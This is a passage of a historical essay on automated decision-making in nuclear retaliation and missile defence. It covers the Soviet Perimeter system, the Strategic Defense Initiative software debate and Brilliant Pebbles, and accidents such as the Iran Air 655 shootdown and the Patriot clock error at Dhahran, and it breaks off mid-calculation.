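American intelligence watched a Soviet rehearsal on 13 November 1984, but it looked like an ordinary test of two missiles, fired 40 minutes apart. Blair (1993) reconstructed the events in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a message that activated a radio station near Moscow. The station ordered the launch of a command rocket from Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket relayed the order to an SS-18 missile in a silo in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka, in the far east.

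### Whether a fully automatic version existed

Blair's article, which first revealed the system to the public, said it would launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were dead or cut off. The article also mentioned a small team at the radio station, but said the team would only carry out "certain mechanical procedures", which made it sound as if they had no say in the launch.

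Blair's main source, Colonel Valery Yarynich, had worked on Perimeter. *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?* (Khodorkovsky, 2026) reports that Yarynich later clarified that the final decision belonged to people in the bunker. The American journalist David Hoffman, who also interviewed Yarynich, took the same view in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand*, writing that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system and rejected it in favour of one with a crew. Accounts differ on the size of the crew. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a magazine article, described a single man with a launch button.

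The chapter in Podvig's book describes an original plan for Perimeter in which the leader would activate the system at the first signs of an attack, and the command rockets would launch automatically unless someone sent a stop order within a set time. This would have allowed the leader to cancel after a false alarm, but the planners may have dropped the idea because the stop order might fail.

In 1985, the year Perimeter entered service, Oleg Belyakov complained in an internal document that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. Belyakov oversaw the defence industry for the Communist Party's Central Committee. Under the proposal, top leaders would have switched the system on in a crisis and notified the adversary. The complaint is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not operating such a system at the time, since Belyakov would hardly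 have complained about the neglect of something already in use.

| Step | American radio rockets | Perimeter with a crew | Automatic system proposed in 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give permission in advance | President, to some commanders | Leadership | Leadership, in a crisis |
| Confirm the attack | Officers | Sensors, with the crew watching | Sensors |
| Decide to retaliate | President, or a commander with advance authority | Duty crew | Nobody at the time |
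| Send the order | Rocket | Rocket | Presumably a rocket |
| Fire the missiles | Launch crews | Machine, for silo missiles | Presumably a machine |

It is less clear whether the equipment could have worked without the crew. In a 2006 comment on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Podvig wrote that Perimeter "did not and does not have" an automatic response. In *Is the Dead Hand back?* (2026), he wrote that the system could work automatically in the 1980s, though the Soviet Union did not operate it that way. The two statements are consistent if the first was about Perimeter as a set of radio rockets and the second was about the whole command system around it. It now seems too strong to say that the Soviet Union never built an automatic system, and safer to say that it never switched one on, as far as anyone can show.

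These accounts are also less independent than they look. The chapter states that there is "almost no information" about the Russian command system and relies mainly on an earlier book by Blair, along with articles by Yarynich. When Blair, Hoffman and Podvig's book agree about the crew, they may partly be repeating Yarynich's testimony. But Blair also interviewed other Russians, and American officials confirmed important details for him. Belyakov's complaint independently supports Yarynich.

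### What Russia has now

In September 2026 three news organisations reported that Russia had greatly enlarged a command bunker inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024 the military bought more than 600 km of electric cable for the site, which it calls Object 1335, and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. The documents mention at least 24 underground chambers, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its "Dead Hand" nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

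Podvig rejects the word "reactivated" because nobody had ever switched the system off. A poster on the history of the unit that runs the site dates the start of construction to 1982 and describes continuing work. Podvig thinks the bunker is one of several reserve command posts and that the upgrade has not changed the system's operating principles. The purchases of cable and steel are strong evidence of construction, but they provide little information about who or what would give a launch order.

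The evidence that Perimeter can retaliate automatically comes from Russian officers. Major General Viktor Khalin, who helped develop Perimeter and later returned to work on its controls, wrote in 2022 that the military was putting its automation system on trial duty at the site. A colonel named Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. Khalin has since written that it has the "technical capability to carry out an automatic retaliatory strike", and that Russia can retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. A person makes the final decision in the automated mode, whereas in the automatic mode the sequence would continue without a new human decision once the leadership had activated the system and the conditions were met.

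Khalin was in a position to know, but he may also have wanted to impress readers of a veterans' newspaper, or foreign governments. He described a capability and did not say that Russia keeps the system in automatic mode.

Podvig thinks it matters little whether a person or a machine acts at this step. If the rule is to launch when a red light comes on, an officer turning a key and an automatic circuit produce the same result. He worries more about the earlier steps, when computers assess the warning data and the leadership issues the preliminary command.

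He seems right about an officer who follows the procedure mechanically, but his own example suggests that officers sometimes don't. In the 1970s the rocket forces' command centre sent a preliminary command by mistake. Only one missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error. A bunker crew would find it harder to recognise an error, because all its lines to the leadership would be dead and it would have little except the sensors to consult. The crew could still wait or keep trying the radio, whereas an automatic circuit would do either only if its designers had thought of it.

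### Perimeter and the pressure to fire early

Yarynich and another Soviet veteran, Zheleznyakov, argued that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely. According to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, they believed its purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders in a crisis. A leader who received a doubtful warning could issue the preliminary command and wait, because others would retaliate if a real attack killed him. No missile would be launched if the alarm was false.

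A simple comparison makes the argument clearer. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, and r the probability that retaliation would still happen if the leader waited and died. Let L be the harm that the leader sees in failing to retaliate, and W the harm of launching because of a false alarm. Firing at once looks better to him only if:

p × (1 − r) × L > (1 − p) × W

Suppose he considers the two harms equal. Without a system like Perimeter, r might be close to zero, and he would fire if he thought an attack more likely than not. If r is 90 per cent, he would fire only if he was at least 91 per cent sure of an attack. These numbers are invented, and a frightened leader would not do the calculation, but such a system might well make him more willing to wait.

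Handwritten notes by Gennady Khromov, who worked for the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission from the 1960s, support part of this. Podvig published them on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2019). Khromov wrote that the order to retaliate could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and that the minutes between warning and impact were for deciding and preparing. The main option was to retaliate after absorbing the attack, partly because this allowed more time to decide. The Soviet Union could not rely on two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack early enough, so its engineers built a command system that did not need a decision before impact.

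Khromov was correcting Podvig's own book, which had treated launch on warning as a main Soviet option. His notes are one insider's account, and they conflict with Blair's view that launch on warning became central to Soviet plans. The notes describe the standing procedure, which leaders might have tried to change in a crisis. Podvig acknowledges that nobody outside Russia really knows whether it has a launch-on-warning option today.

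### Secrecy and false triggers

A retaliatory system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Joint Chiefs understood this in the 1960s, when they suggested telling Moscow about their retaliatory doctrine if the president adopted it, and so did Belyakov, whose proposal included notifying the adversary. The Soviet government nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, so an American planner might have believed that a strike on the Kremlin would prevent retaliation when the strike could have triggered it.

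This objection is strong against Perimeter as a deterrent to the United States, but it does not weaken Yarynich's argument. Soviet leaders knew about the system, and only they had to believe in it for it to calm them. The system is also less secret now. LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets* reported that in July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, publicly told President Donald Trump to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be.

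False triggers are a more serious problem. Perimeter required several conditions at once, so a single faulty sensor should not have triggered it, but one event could satisfy two conditions. A nuclear accident or a terrorist bomb near Moscow would register as an explosion and might also cut the lines to the General Staff. An earthquake could break cables and set off the seismic sensors, although detectors for other effects of a nuclear explosion should then detect nothing.

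The preliminary command would normally prevent disaster in such a case, because the leadership would not have issued it. The danger is greater in a crisis, when the leader could issue the command before any attack. An explosion and a loss of contact would then be enough to give the crew authority to launch, or to start the sequence if the system was in automatic mode. Blair also thought the risk of accidental launch clearly rose in a crisis, though he considered its size impossible to know.

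### Why retaliation can wait

A Sprint crew might have had one or two seconds to approve a shot, while Perimeter could allow up to an hour. A retaliatory strike is aimed at cities or bases, which stay in place, so the deadline comes from the risk that an attack will destroy the retaliating weapons or kill the people who control them.

Weapons that can survive an attack therefore preserve the ability to retaliate, much as a fast launch does. Submarines do this best. Mobile missiles and very hard silos also help, though less reliably, since an attacker may find the missiles and hit the silos. With enough survivable weapons, a government can leave the decision to a person, check the warning against actual explosions and even wait for a successor to take charge. A defence against warheads in their last minute of flight has no such substitute for speed.

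The means of sending the order must survive too, which is why airborne command posts, radio rockets and mountain bunkers exist. Thomas Power, who commanded SAC, said that without communications "all I command is my desk". Britain has a simpler arrangement, in which the prime minister decides in advance and a submarine commander carries out the decision. Each new prime minister writes a letter to the commanders of the country's missile submarines, who are to open it only if they conclude that an attack has destroyed the government.

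### What "never fully automated" means

No government is known to have operated a system that could fire nuclear weapons without any human decision between peacetime and launch. This is the best-supported form of the claim, which writers often make, that no country has ever fully automated nuclear launch. Even the system Belyakov wanted would have required a human decision, because leaders would have had to switch it on. Safeguard also required one, because its computers could launch nuclear interceptors only after people had released them.

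A stronger version is that a person always decides on retaliation after the attack has begun. This appears true of the United States, where the Cold War is fairly well documented, although some records remain secret. Yarynich's account supports it for the Soviet Union, and Podvig knows of no document showing that Perimeter ever ran in fully automatic mode. Whether it is true of Russia today is uncertain. If Khalin is right, the leadership could make its last decision during a crisis, before any missile is fired, and leave the rest to machines.

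The claim is false if it means that people controlled every step. Perimeter's rockets would have launched silo missiles without any action by their crews, and both countries use automated sensors and computers to report an attack.

Much less evidence exists for most other nuclear states. North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 requires a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. That may be a standing order to officers, like the American instructions of 1959, and the law does not mention a machine. China, India, Pakistan and Israel have published little about how they would retaliate if their leaders were killed. This is weak evidence about whether they have a system like Perimeter, which had been in service for more than eight years before Blair described it in public.

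## The Strategic Defense Initiative and the dispute over machine decisions, 1983 to 1993

In a television address on 23 March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. Perimeter could give its crew up to an hour to decide on retaliation, but the defence Reagan proposed would have had to start shooting within minutes of an attack.

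Reagan wanted to protect people as well as missile silos. According to *A Shield in Space?* (Lakoff and York, 1989), he decided on the Strategic Defense Initiative without consulting his cabinet or the Defense and State Departments. York had directed the Pentagon's research under Eisenhower and Kennedy, and he and Lakoff both considered the project a serious mistake. The 1972 treaty on missile defences allowed research into new kinds of defence, so work could begin at once.

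The planners wanted at least three layers of weapons, one for each phase of a missile's flight. Safeguard's designers had meant to attack warheads only after the missile's engines had stopped, so the layer for the boost phase was new. A missile is a fragile target in that phase, and destroying a large Soviet one would eliminate about ten warheads and any decoys before they reached the later layers. But the weapons would have to be in orbit to get close enough in time, and would have to fire very soon after the missile's launch.

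### Two or three minutes

At a hearing in April 1984, senators asked whether the system would leave the president out of the decision to fire. A speech that month by Donald Latham, the Pentagon official responsible for command, control, communications and intelligence, shows why they might ask. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fast Track For C3I* (1984) reports that Latham told an Air Force Association symposium he expected the defence to be "almost automatic". To destroy missiles in the boost phase, he said, it had to be "activated within two to three minutes after the boosters leave the ground".

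Satellites need about a minute to detect a launch. That would leave one or two minutes to decide that it was an attack, get permission and send the order. In Blair's account of the modern procedure for retaliation, staff reach the president between the fourth and ninth minutes. A president could therefore have authorised a boost-phase defence before a launch, but could hardly have done so afterwards.

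Waiting longer to launch interceptors would have been expensive because the defence would have needed more satellites. Suppose that a missile's engines burn for five minutes and an interceptor in orbit flies towards it at 6 km per second. An interceptor that leaves at minute two has 180 seconds to reach the missile and can travel 1,080 km. If it leaves at minute three, it can travel only 720 km. Each satellite then covers 44 per cent of the area it would cover with the earlier launch, so the defender needs more than twice as many satellites to cover the same launch sites. The Soviet Union could also shorten the time available by building missiles that burned their fuel faster.

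Latham described four battle managers, one for the whole system and one for each phase. Battle management is the computing that turns sensor data into tracks, assigns weapons to targets and times their launch. The midcourse and terminal managers would receive "engagement authority" before they fought. The magazine's account of his boost-phase manager mentions no such authority. This may be an omission, but it is consistent with how little time there was for a person to intervene in that phase.

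He also worried that the weapons might shoot at a harmless rocket. The United States, the Soviet Union and other countries launched about 500 missiles a year, or one every 17 or 18 hours, and American officers had to assess each one. The Soviet Union had recently fired many missiles from operational silos and submarines in a short period, apparently without attacking anyone. If the computers mistook one harmless launch in a thousand for an attack, weapons that were always free to fire would shoot at a harmless rocket about once every two years. If a president enabled them only during a two-week crisis, there would be about 19 launches in that time, and the chance of a mistake at the same error rate would be about 2 per cent.

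That is a good argument for keeping the weapons switched off in normal times, as Safeguard's designers had also planned. It is less reassuring about a crisis, when a mistaken shot would do the most harm. If American satellites destroyed a Soviet test missile, Soviet leaders might think that a war had started.

A mistaken defensive shot would still be far less serious than mistaken retaliation. The Eastport Study Group was a panel that advised the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the Pentagon office in charge of the programme. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) said that the space weapons under study could not damage anything on the ground. The panel insisted on human control of strategic forces, but thought that a purely defensive force might need less of it than an offensive one. Eisenhower had drawn a similar distinction in the 1950s, and it was easier to defend for weapons without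 nuclear warheads.

### Why Parnas resigned

David Parnas, a computer scientist and long-standing consultant to the Navy, belonged to the same panel until he resigned on 28 June 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* reported that he was the first scientist hired by the organisation who was known to have quit. He had no objection to military research and had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years. His *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), a set of eight short essays, argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software that SDI needed.

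His first essay explains why software is less reliable than other engineering products. Engineers can usually describe a bridge or an amplifier with continuous functions, in which a small change in input causes a small change in output, so a few measurements show how it will behave between the measured points. But a tiny change in one condition can send a program down a different path. Computer hardware has the same property, but it consists of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely, while the parts of a large program are nearly all different.

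Testing every case is impossible. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all.

Programmers get round this by trial and error. They release a program when they are finding new errors slowly enough, and then correct it as people use it. Parnas mentioned programmers who travelled to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. But an SDI battle would be over before anyone could repair the program, and he saw little possibility that people could intervene during the fighting.

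Several other features of SDI made this worse. The programmers would have to make assumptions about Soviet missiles and decoys, which the Soviet Union could change on the day of the attack. The attack might destroy an unpredictable combination of computers, sensors and communication links. The program would also have to meet strict deadlines, though its designers would not know how many objects it would need to track. Engineers had built software that kept working when parts of it failed, but in his experience only where the failures were rare, independent and of a familiar kind.

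He did not expect mathematics to solve the problem. Researchers could prove that some programs met their specifications, but all the proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft apparently by John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied that no law of computer science made it impossible to verify even the most complex programs. This seems correct, and better tools could overcome the limit on size. But a proof shows only that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification describes the wrong decoy, a program that meets it will still shoot at the wrong object.

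Another popular hope was artificial intelligence, which at the time usually meant asking human experts for their rules of thumb and programming a computer to follow them. Parnas trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones, because programmers kept adding rules for new cases until nobody could predict what the program would do. He also doubted that there were any experts who could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy as both coasted through space. These objections do not apply directly to programs that learn from data, but such programs would have had a related difficulty, since nobody had data from a real attack.

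The dispute soon became public. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky recalls writing about SDI's software problem for *The Atlantic* that June. He believes his article was the first on the problem in a popular magazine. Later that year, four prominent computer scientists debated the subject at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Charles Seitz, who served on the panel with Parnas, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he was not convinced that the system was feasible or that it was infeasible.

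### The Eastport group's looser design

Seitz and the rest of the panel, who called themselves the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days that summer. They concluded that the country could develop the necessary computers and software within several years, but only if it designed the whole system differently.

They agreed with Parnas about more than the press coverage suggested. They too believed there were fairly rigid limits to how complex and reliable software could be. They called battle management the most important problem in strategic defence and criticised the companies that drew up the first designs. These companies had started with sensors and weapons and treated the software as something to add afterwards, at less than 5 per cent of the total cost.

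The early designs relied on a central file that tracked every object in the battle. A computer could use it to assign a weapon to every target and ensure that no two weapons went after the same one. The Eastport Study Group estimated that such tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent, while making the software much harder to write and test. They preferred to divide the satellites into battle groups, each of which would handle the targets near it and report a summary to the level above. If a group lost contact with the others, it could keep operating on its own. A few tasks still needed close coordination, including the exercise of central command authority.

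The group also used this design to answer doubts about testing. They pointed out that the United States had confidence in its offensive nuclear forces without ever having tested them in a full-scale war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. If a missile hits its target in 16 tests out of 20, planners can expect about 80 per cent of such missiles to hit. The same reasoning would apply to a loosely coordinated defence, so tests of a small part would show how the whole would perform. The group also wanted very large numbers of simulated battles, and regular exercises in which operators would feed simulated data into the real system in orbit.

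The strength of the comparison depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose a defence has 1,000 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. If they fail independently, about 800 will succeed, and the number will very rarely fall below 760. Now add a 10 per cent chance that they share a programming error that appears only in a large battle and makes them all fail. The average falls only to 720, but the actual outcome is either about 800 successes or none. Tests of single interceptors would give the same results in both cases. The false alarms of 1980 had also come from a single shared fault.

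The two sides also had different goals. Parnas judged the software against Reagan's promise to make nuclear missiles obsolete, which required enough confidence in the defence to rely on it. The panel did not expect early deployments to provide a near-perfect defence, but thought they would be useful if they made Soviet planners less certain that an attack would succeed. Both could be right, because a loose collection of interceptors might destroy enough missiles to worry an attacker without being reliable enough for the United States to give up its own nuclear weapons.

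Neither side paid as much attention to weapons firing when they should not. Making interceptors independent of one another can increase this risk. If 100 interceptors are in range of a harmless rocket, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking it, the chance that at least one will do so is about 1 per cent. A defence can still work if many interceptors wrongly hold fire, but one that wrongly fires may cause a crisis. Requiring a central order to release the weapons would reduce this risk, which is probably a better reason for keeping the requirement than any gain in efficiency.

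### The 1988 assessment and the problem of trust

Congress then asked its own technical advisory agency, the Office of Technology Assessment, whether the software was feasible. The agency's *SDI* (1988) drew on a panel of outside advisers that included both Parnas and Seitz. The report called dependable software "a formidable challenge" because it would be difficult to test realistically. It projected that the first version of the defence, which the Pentagon hoped to deploy in the mid to late 1990s, would destroy between a few and a modest fraction of the warheads in a Soviet missile attack, even on optimistic assumptions. The Defense Department refused to let the agency publish the report's three chapters on Soviet countermeasures.

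Their best-known conclusion was that there was a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first real battle, meaning that its performance would fall by 90 per cent or more. They had noticed that large programs, such as those that ran the long-distance telephone network, became highly dependable only after long use and many corrections. A missile defence would presumably be used in only one nuclear attack, so its software could not be corrected through repeated use in battle.

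The fullest defence of SDI's software on these points came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported the programme, in *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989). The paper correctly points out that "significant" here meant large enough to take seriously, and that newspapers had wrongly reported it as meaning "likely". Critics had spoken of up to 100 million lines of code, twice as many as the telephone network used and more than a hundred times the size of Safeguard's battle programs. The paper replies that this assumed a single central program, and that many small programs on separate computers would be easier to write, to test and to replace one at a time. It also argues that commanders could find out through testing how the software would behave, because a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one.

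The argument for decentralisation is stronger than the argument for simulation. Running millions of simulated variations would find many mistakes in how a program handles the attacks its designers have thought of. But simulation designers have to guess how Soviet decoys, jamming and nuclear explosions would affect the sensors, and the programmers would probably have made the same guesses. Safeguard's engineers had faced the same problem on a smaller scale.

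This makes it hard to trust such a system with authority to fire. A general who gives an officer permission to shoot can watch the officer in exercises, ask for reasons and rely on the officer's ordinary judgement in a situation nobody foresaw. With an untested program, the general has only simulations. A person who must approve the start of the battle can prevent some mistakes, for example when the computers report an attack at a time of low tension and no other sensor detects it. But that approval doesn't correct the program's choice of targets afterwards.

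The case against trusting the computers is weaker for false alarms than for failures during a real attack. Nobody could rehearse a Soviet attack, but the computers could have been tested on real rocket launches with the weapons switched off. At 500 launches a year, a three-year trial would have covered 1,500. If the computers had mistaken none of these for an attack, a standard statistical rule would put the false alarm rate below about 1 in 500 launches, with 95 per cent confidence. Such a trial would have been good evidence about false alarms in peacetime, but much weaker evidence about a crisis, when the Soviet Union might launch many missiles and satellites at once or interfere with American sensors.

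### Brilliant Pebbles

By 1989 the organisation was studying Brilliant Pebbles, a design that took the Eastport group's advice much further. It would consist of thousands of small, fairly cheap satellites in low orbit, each with its own sensors and a computer as powerful as a Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the 1970s. A satellite would destroy a missile shortly after take-off by crashing into it, without explosives.

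People would give the order to start the battle. Each satellite would receive it over either of two separate channels, possibly one laser and one radio. After that, according to the Heritage Foundation, the interceptors would have "essentially complete autonomy". They would find missiles, choose among them and pursue them with little or no central guidance. Two might pursue the same missile, which the designers accepted because it allowed simpler software.

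Geometry partly explains the large numbers. The Eastport group had assumed that a weapon in orbit could reach targets up to 2,000 km away. A circle of that radius covers about 12.6 million square km, or 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface. If all the Soviet missiles rose from one small area, only 100 out of 4,000 evenly spread interceptors would be close enough to attack them during the boost phase.

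Autonomy also had a military advantage. An attacker could cripple a centrally controlled system by destroying its command satellites or jamming its links, but would have to destroy Brilliant Pebbles one by one. In a letter at the start of the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990), the defence secretary called the concept one of the programme's biggest breakthroughs. He expected it to cut the cost of a first system from $69 billion to about $55 billion. Two groups of outside scientists had reviewed the concept and found nothing that made it technically impossible, though they recommended improvements.

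As with Safeguard, people had to release the system but had little control over each shot, because nobody could have reviewed hundreds of choices in a battle of a few minutes. Latham had said in 1984 that commanders must be able to stand a defence down. To stand down Brilliant Pebbles, they would have had to reach thousands of satellites, perhaps through the jamming that autonomy was supposed to overcome. An enabling order that expired after a few minutes would have reduced the danger of a stand-down order not getting through, but the defence would have stopped if commanders could not renew it.

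The design also left the risk of a shared error. The Heritage Foundation argued that if one small part of a decentralised system failed, the rest would not fail with it. This is true of a broken sensor or a destroyed satellite, but doubtful for software, because thousands of mass-produced interceptors would presumably have run the same program and made the same mistake about the same decoy.

It is also unclear who would have given the order. The Heritage Foundation wrote of "a direct authorization from a military commander", not from the president. A commander on duty could have responded more quickly than the president, but would still have had only a minute or two to authorise a boost-phase defence. In practice, the commander or the president would probably have had to enable the system in a crisis, before any launch, or the president would have had to give the commander standing permission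 like that of the 1950s. SDI's defenders could truthfully promise that a person would start the battle without specifying who would do so or when.

### Why the programme ended

Congress had never been as enthusiastic as Reagan, and it began to cut the programme's budget. By about 1990, Time wrote that clearly no defence could be the impenetrable shield Reagan had imagined, and a Senate staff member compared the hopes for Brilliant Pebbles to a desperate last pass in football. In July 1991 a Senate committee approved $4.6 billion for SDI and kept Brilliant Pebbles in the programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Plan OKd by Senate Panel*. The House of Representatives had voted for $2.7 billion, with nothing for Brilliant Pebbles.

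The Soviet Union broke up that December, which removed much of the reason for a defence against thousands of warheads. In September 1992 the programme's director, Henry Cooper, complained about further cuts. Some senators thought the reduced budget would still allow deployment around 2002, but Cooper (1992), in *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*, said that it would not. The Clinton administration renamed the organisation in 1993 and gave priority to defences against shorter-range missiles, and Brilliant Pebbles never entered service.

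SDI ended for financial and political reasons before anyone had to write its full battle software. Parnas had predicted that 20 more years of research would not enable him to build it, and the cancellation did not test that prediction. His opponents accepted one of his main points, that a large central program would be too unreliable, and the Pentagon adopted the Eastport group's looser structure instead. By the end, few officials were still promising to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

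The senators' question of 1984 also had a fairly clear answer, at least for missiles in the boost phase. The president could take part by deciding in advance, but could not be consulted after a launch. Officials had still not settled whether a president would release such weapons before an attack or leave that to a commander, or how either could know that the software could be trusted.

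## Accidents with automated air and missile defences, 1988 to 2026

Unlike the Strategic Defense Initiative, conventional defences against aircraft and shorter-range missiles have been used in combat many times. When they shot down the wrong aircraft or failed to stop a missile, governments often investigated and published at least some of their findings.

Most of these cases involve one of two American systems. Aegis combines the radar, computers and missiles aboard the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Patriot is the Army's mobile defence against aircraft and short-range missiles. Many ships also carry Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting at missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. The crew chooses how much each system does automatically.

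### Operating modes

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes four settings for Aegis in his book *Army of None* (2018). In the manual setting, people carry out each engagement themselves. Two intermediate settings automate more of the steps, but a person must still act before the ship fires. Only the last setting, Auto-Special, puts people on the loop instead of in it, because the computer fires at anything that fits rules the crew entered beforehand unless somebody stops it. Patriot also has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator orders each shot, and an automatic one.

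Phalanx can search, track and fire by itself. The crew can also put it in automatic mode with "hold fire" on, which presumably lets the gun do everything except shoot. One of the Phalanx guns on the cruiser USS Vincennes was in this state on the day in 1988 when the ship shot down an airliner with other weapons, according to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

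Crews choose the faster modes because some attacks leave very little time. A missile flying just above the sea stays hidden behind the horizon for most of its flight. Radar can first detect it at a distance of about 4.1 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. For a radar 15 m above the water and a missile at 5 m, that is 25 km, which a missile flying at 270 m per second covers in 93 seconds. If four arrive together and an officer spends 25 seconds on each, the fourth hits the ship before the officer has finished. The interceptors also need time to fly, so the officer has less than 93 seconds to act.

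Officers also remember attacks in which ships did not fire in their own defence. In May 1987 two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors while its Phalanx was on standby. The United States then gave its commanders in the Gulf revised rules of engagement, which stressed that they did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first.

Automatic mode can also cause accidents. In February 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released a cloud of metal strips to confuse an incoming missile. The Phalanx aboard a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the cloud, and some of its rounds hit the Missouri.

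### Iran Air Flight 655, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, compared the crew's memories with the ship's data tapes. Aegis had tracked the flight accurately. The Airbus climbed steadily inside its air corridor and sent a civilian identification code throughout. Shortly before the ship fired, the tapes recorded the plane at about 12,400 feet (3.8 km) and 380 knots. The sailor responsible for identification remembered it descending at 7,800 feet and 445 knots.

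The mistake about the Airbus's identity began with a badly designed piece of equipment. Aircraft answer a radio query with a code, and the sailor used a separate control box to send queries and read the replies. After he selected the Airbus as it left the airport, the symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but for nearly 90 seconds the box kept checking for replies from the area around the airport. It displayed a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, whose signal travelled unusually far in that day's weather. The sailor announced a possible F-14, and another sailor put that label on the large screens.

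The crew had chances to correct this. A sailor checked the airline schedule but found no matching flight, which the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes to the dark room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure. One man jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to show he had heard.

The crew then got the Airbus's altitude wrong. The sailor reading out the track gave correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 nautical miles (28 km) away. After that he reported it was descending, and toward the end he was yelling, though his own console showed it climbing. Fogarty thought the sailor might have misread the display, or called out the range, which was falling, and others had taken it for the altitude. Navy doctors suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening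 unconsciously rejects data that don't fit. The large screens could not show altitude. The officer advising Rogers on air defence could see the altitude on a small display in front of him, but relied on the voice reports.

Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, estimated that he had less than a minute for the decision itself, because he was mostly occupied with the gunboats. One of the ship's guns had jammed, and a hard turn to bring the other to bear had thrown books and loose equipment off the desks. Rogers had planned to fire when the aircraft was 20 nautical miles away but waited until it was about ten, partly because he had no other electronic evidence that it was a fighter.

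Some of the ship's precautions could hardly have worked on an airliner. The crew aimed a fire-control radar at the Airbus, but airliners don't normally carry equipment that would detect this. The crew sent half of the warnings on a military frequency. They addressed those on the civilian frequency to an "unidentified aircraft", and the pilot was probably busy talking to air traffic controllers. The crew then took the lack of an answer as evidence of hostility.

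Experience may also have misled them. In the month before, American ships in the area challenged aircraft 150 times. Of these challenges, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners, although more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week.

The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. Crist thought that the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the report probably did not determine the decision to fire. He considered an unidentified aircraft that flew straight at the ship during a battle and ignored warnings a possible attacker at any height. But the captain of the frigate USS Sides, about 18 nautical miles away, tracked the same aircraft and judged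 it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not flying towards his ship.

The false information aboard the Vincennes also reached the public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe first said that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor.

Most of the evidence about Flight 655 counts against its common use as a warning against automated weapons. Apart from the control box, the machines gave correct information, and people misread it and decided to fire. A rule against firing on any climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved the Airbus, but it would also have given attackers an easy disguise, since Iranian military aircraft had sometimes used civilian codes and followed civilian routes. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the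 type of aircraft it was tracking.

### The clock error at Dhahran, February 1991

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer measured time.

After the radar first detected an object, the computer used the missile's speed and the time to predict where a Scud would be a moment later. It then examined only the range gate, a small region around that point. If the object appeared there, the computer treated it as a Scud and kept tracking it.

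The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has infinitely many digits, as one third does in decimal. The computer's 24-bit registers cut them off, which made the stored number too small by 0.000000095367. The error grew with the count:

- 100 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second
- 3,600,000 × 0.000000095367 = 0.3433 seconds
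- 0.3433 seconds × 2,000 m per second = 687 m

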